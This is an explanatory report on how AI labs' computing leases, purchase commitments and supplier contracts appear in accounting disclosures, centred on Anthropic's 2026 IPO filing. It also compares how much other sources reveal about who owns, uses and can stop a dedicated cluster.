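A customer records a lease on its balance sheet only when the supplier makes the asset available. Until then, the customer discloses the lease in a note to the accounts as signed but not started. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about $321.4 billion in such leases at the end of June 2026, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

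A lab that buys a service reports its minimum payments as purchase commitments instead. Anthropic's rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion over the same six months. Some commitments fall under more than one of Anthropic's measures, so adding the measures together counts some money twice. The October prospectus left the total blank, and journalists working from it reached different figures. Forlini's was between $542 billion and $567 billion, Tully's (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* was $630 billion, and Kahn's was as much as $750 billion. The $900.9 billion total dates from November.

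The supplier in a service contract reports remaining performance obligations, meaning revenue that customers have contracted to pay for work it hasn't yet done. Microsoft had $625 billion of these from business customers at the end of December 2025 and told investors that about 45% came from OpenAI, which works out to roughly $281 billion.

At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $523 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recognized. Its quarterly report also listed $248 billion that it had committed to pay on leases that had not started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI runs for only five years. If Oracle signed some of those leases to serve OpenAI, it will owe rent for at least ten years after that contract ends.

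CoreWeave, the smallest of the three suppliers, reported a backlog of $132.5 billion for the September 2026 quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Backlog is slightly broader than remaining performance obligations. At that quarter's revenue of $3.66 billion, CoreWeave would need about nine years to fulfill the backlog.

A supplier can omit contracts of a year or less from these figures, so hourly rental hardly appears. If a customer can leave without a penalty, the supplier counts only the payments due before the earliest exit date. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic could bring in up to $120.5 billion, but SpaceX would count only a few months of payments under this rule. Leases have their own disclosure rules, so two suppliers with identical clusters could report very different obligations if one had a lease and the other a service contract.

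### Customers without names

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer accounts for 10% or more of its annual revenue, but not to name the customer. CoreWeave, for example, identifies its largest customer only by a letter. Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, got 33% of its revenue in the September quarter from one customer, according to Sean.

An outsider can sometimes identify an unnamed company by comparing both companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors checked Anthropic's amended prospectus against what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026, and found 18 relationships. Both companies named each other in only four. Only Anthropic named the other company in eight, only the other company named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about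 $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus does not attribute to Akamai. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but called it "Customer B" in a later quarterly report.

Suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large relative to their revenue. Akamai's contract is worth about 39% of its revenue each year, compared with 4.1% for Alphabet and 2.1% for Microsoft, neither of which named Anthropic. But Amazon named it at 1.5%, and the comparison covers only seven companies, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Readers can also sometimes identify an unnamed company from the amount disclosed. Alphabet reported a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company", and Anthropic's prospectus lists Google, Alphabet's subsidiary, as a source of up to $20 billion.

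Accounting rules treat dealings between related parties, such as a company and its major shareholder, separately because the two may not bargain as strangers would. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft accounted for its stake of about 27% by recording a share of OpenAI's profits and losses. Under American rules, a company accounted for this way is a related party, so Microsoft must disclose any material transactions with OpenAI.

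The related-party section of an American prospectus covers shareholders with more than 5% of a class of *voting* shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Cape Fear Advisors points out that Amazon and Google therefore fall outside the section, although Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Anthropic describes those spending commitments elsewhere in the prospectus, so someone who read only the related-party section would miss them.

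### What the share offerings revealed

A company must file a detailed registration statement, usually Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the American public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, published one in May 2026 and raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), published its filing in October and raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

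OpenAI said on June 8 that it had also submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026), but it has not published it. A company can wait to publish its filing until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI's offering in 2027. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may therefore already have a description of OpenAI's main computing contracts that the public can't see, but its job is to protect investors, not to monitor training runs.

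Outsiders know some of OpenAI's costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. On AIStockWire's list of computing contracts, Anthropic is the only buyer with contracts marked non-cancelable, which total $441.7 billion. Anthropic has published its terms and most other labs haven't, so the other labs' contracts aren't necessarily easier to leave.

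A supplier's disclosures can also reveal the terms of its deal with a lab. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May, the announcement gave the number of chips but not the price. SpaceX's filing that month, summarised by inter.capital, disclosed the payments of $1.25 billion a month and the 90-day exit right, five months before Anthropic's own filing.

Anthropic's IPO filing gave the first official breakdown of what its computing was for. Of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The breakdown covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what any one cluster was used for.

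The filing also showed that Anthropic had paid for little of its infrastructure upfront, spending only $482 million on property and equipment in those six months. Some of its power and data-center agreements last 20 years and require it to cover uncapped fuel costs. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center company's power contract. Its chip leases from Broadcom last only five years, so it will have to keep installing new chips at these sites or pay for power it doesn't need.

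Anthropic can pay its rent to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Interest is normally 9% a year, rising to 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period", and is added to the debt each quarter. Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash.

Yet it can be hard to tell who owns the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A company created for the purpose would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment had no public confirmation that the deal had closed. If a future law put duties on a cluster's owner, they might fall on a financing company with no engineers and no access to the building. A duty on the operator would therefore be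 more useful.

### What companies can leave out

Investors usually see only a company's description of its supply contracts. SEC rules require a company to file material contracts outside its ordinary business, and ordinary contracts on which its business substantially depends. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing includes five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and one chip lease. It includes none of the cloud service contracts, under which Anthropic owes three suppliers at least $276 billion. Anthropic may have reasoned, as SpaceX did, that it doesn't substantially depend on any one of these contracts.

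Companies can also leave information out of what they file if they treat it as private or confidential and it is not material, under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules. The company marks each omission with three asterisks in square brackets. Since 2019, companies have not needed permission in advance, though SEC staff can ask for the full text and object to the omissions.

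Anthropic withheld the price of each pod (a group of chips), the revenue targets that can unlock funding from Google, and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock funding from Amazon. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and investors who know the total cost of a contract may not need the price per chip. But a regulator would need that price to work out how much computing the lab had bought. Anthropic's minimum spending of $110 billion with Amazon over ten years would pay for about 500,000 chips running continuously at $2.50 per chip-hour, or about 250,000 at $5.

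### Other ways to find out

The EU AI Act requires a developer to document how much computing it used to train a model, how long the training took, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't get it. The list of required items in Annex XI does not include the infrastructure provider's name or what it charged. The AI Office could therefore learn the size of a training run to within a few percent without learning whose machine it ran on.

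Courts can compel much more disclosure, because a judge can order both companies to produce contracts, internal messages and scheduling records, and lawyers can question the engineers under oath. This is probably the best way to find out whether a supplier had a contractual right to stop a run, but it requires a lawsuit and is slow. Microsoft announced its supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020, and six years later the parties were still filing evidence about it, much of which remains sealed.

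Estimates like Epoch AI's are public and can appear while a site is still under construction. They also depend least on the companies' cooperation, since satellite images don't require the owner to file anything. But the margin of error is large. If the estimate for New Carlisle is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site's IT power could be from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Satellite images also can't show who uses the site.

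The table shows what each source would normally reveal about a dedicated cluster.

| Source | Owner | User | Size | Price | Purpose | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's regular accounts | Usually, unless a financing company holds the chips | Sometimes, often only as a letter | In dollars | Rarely | No | No |
| Share-offering documents | Main suppliers, not always the chips' owner | Yes | In dollars, occasionally in chips | Totals, but few unit prices | For the company as a whole | Exit rights and notice periods |
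| EU technical documentation (regulators only) | Not required | Yes, as the model's developer | Training compute for each model | No | Training | No |
| Court discovery (the parties, and the public if unsealed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's tracking | Usually | Often a presumption | Power, usually within a factor of 1.4 | No | Sometimes, from company statements | No |
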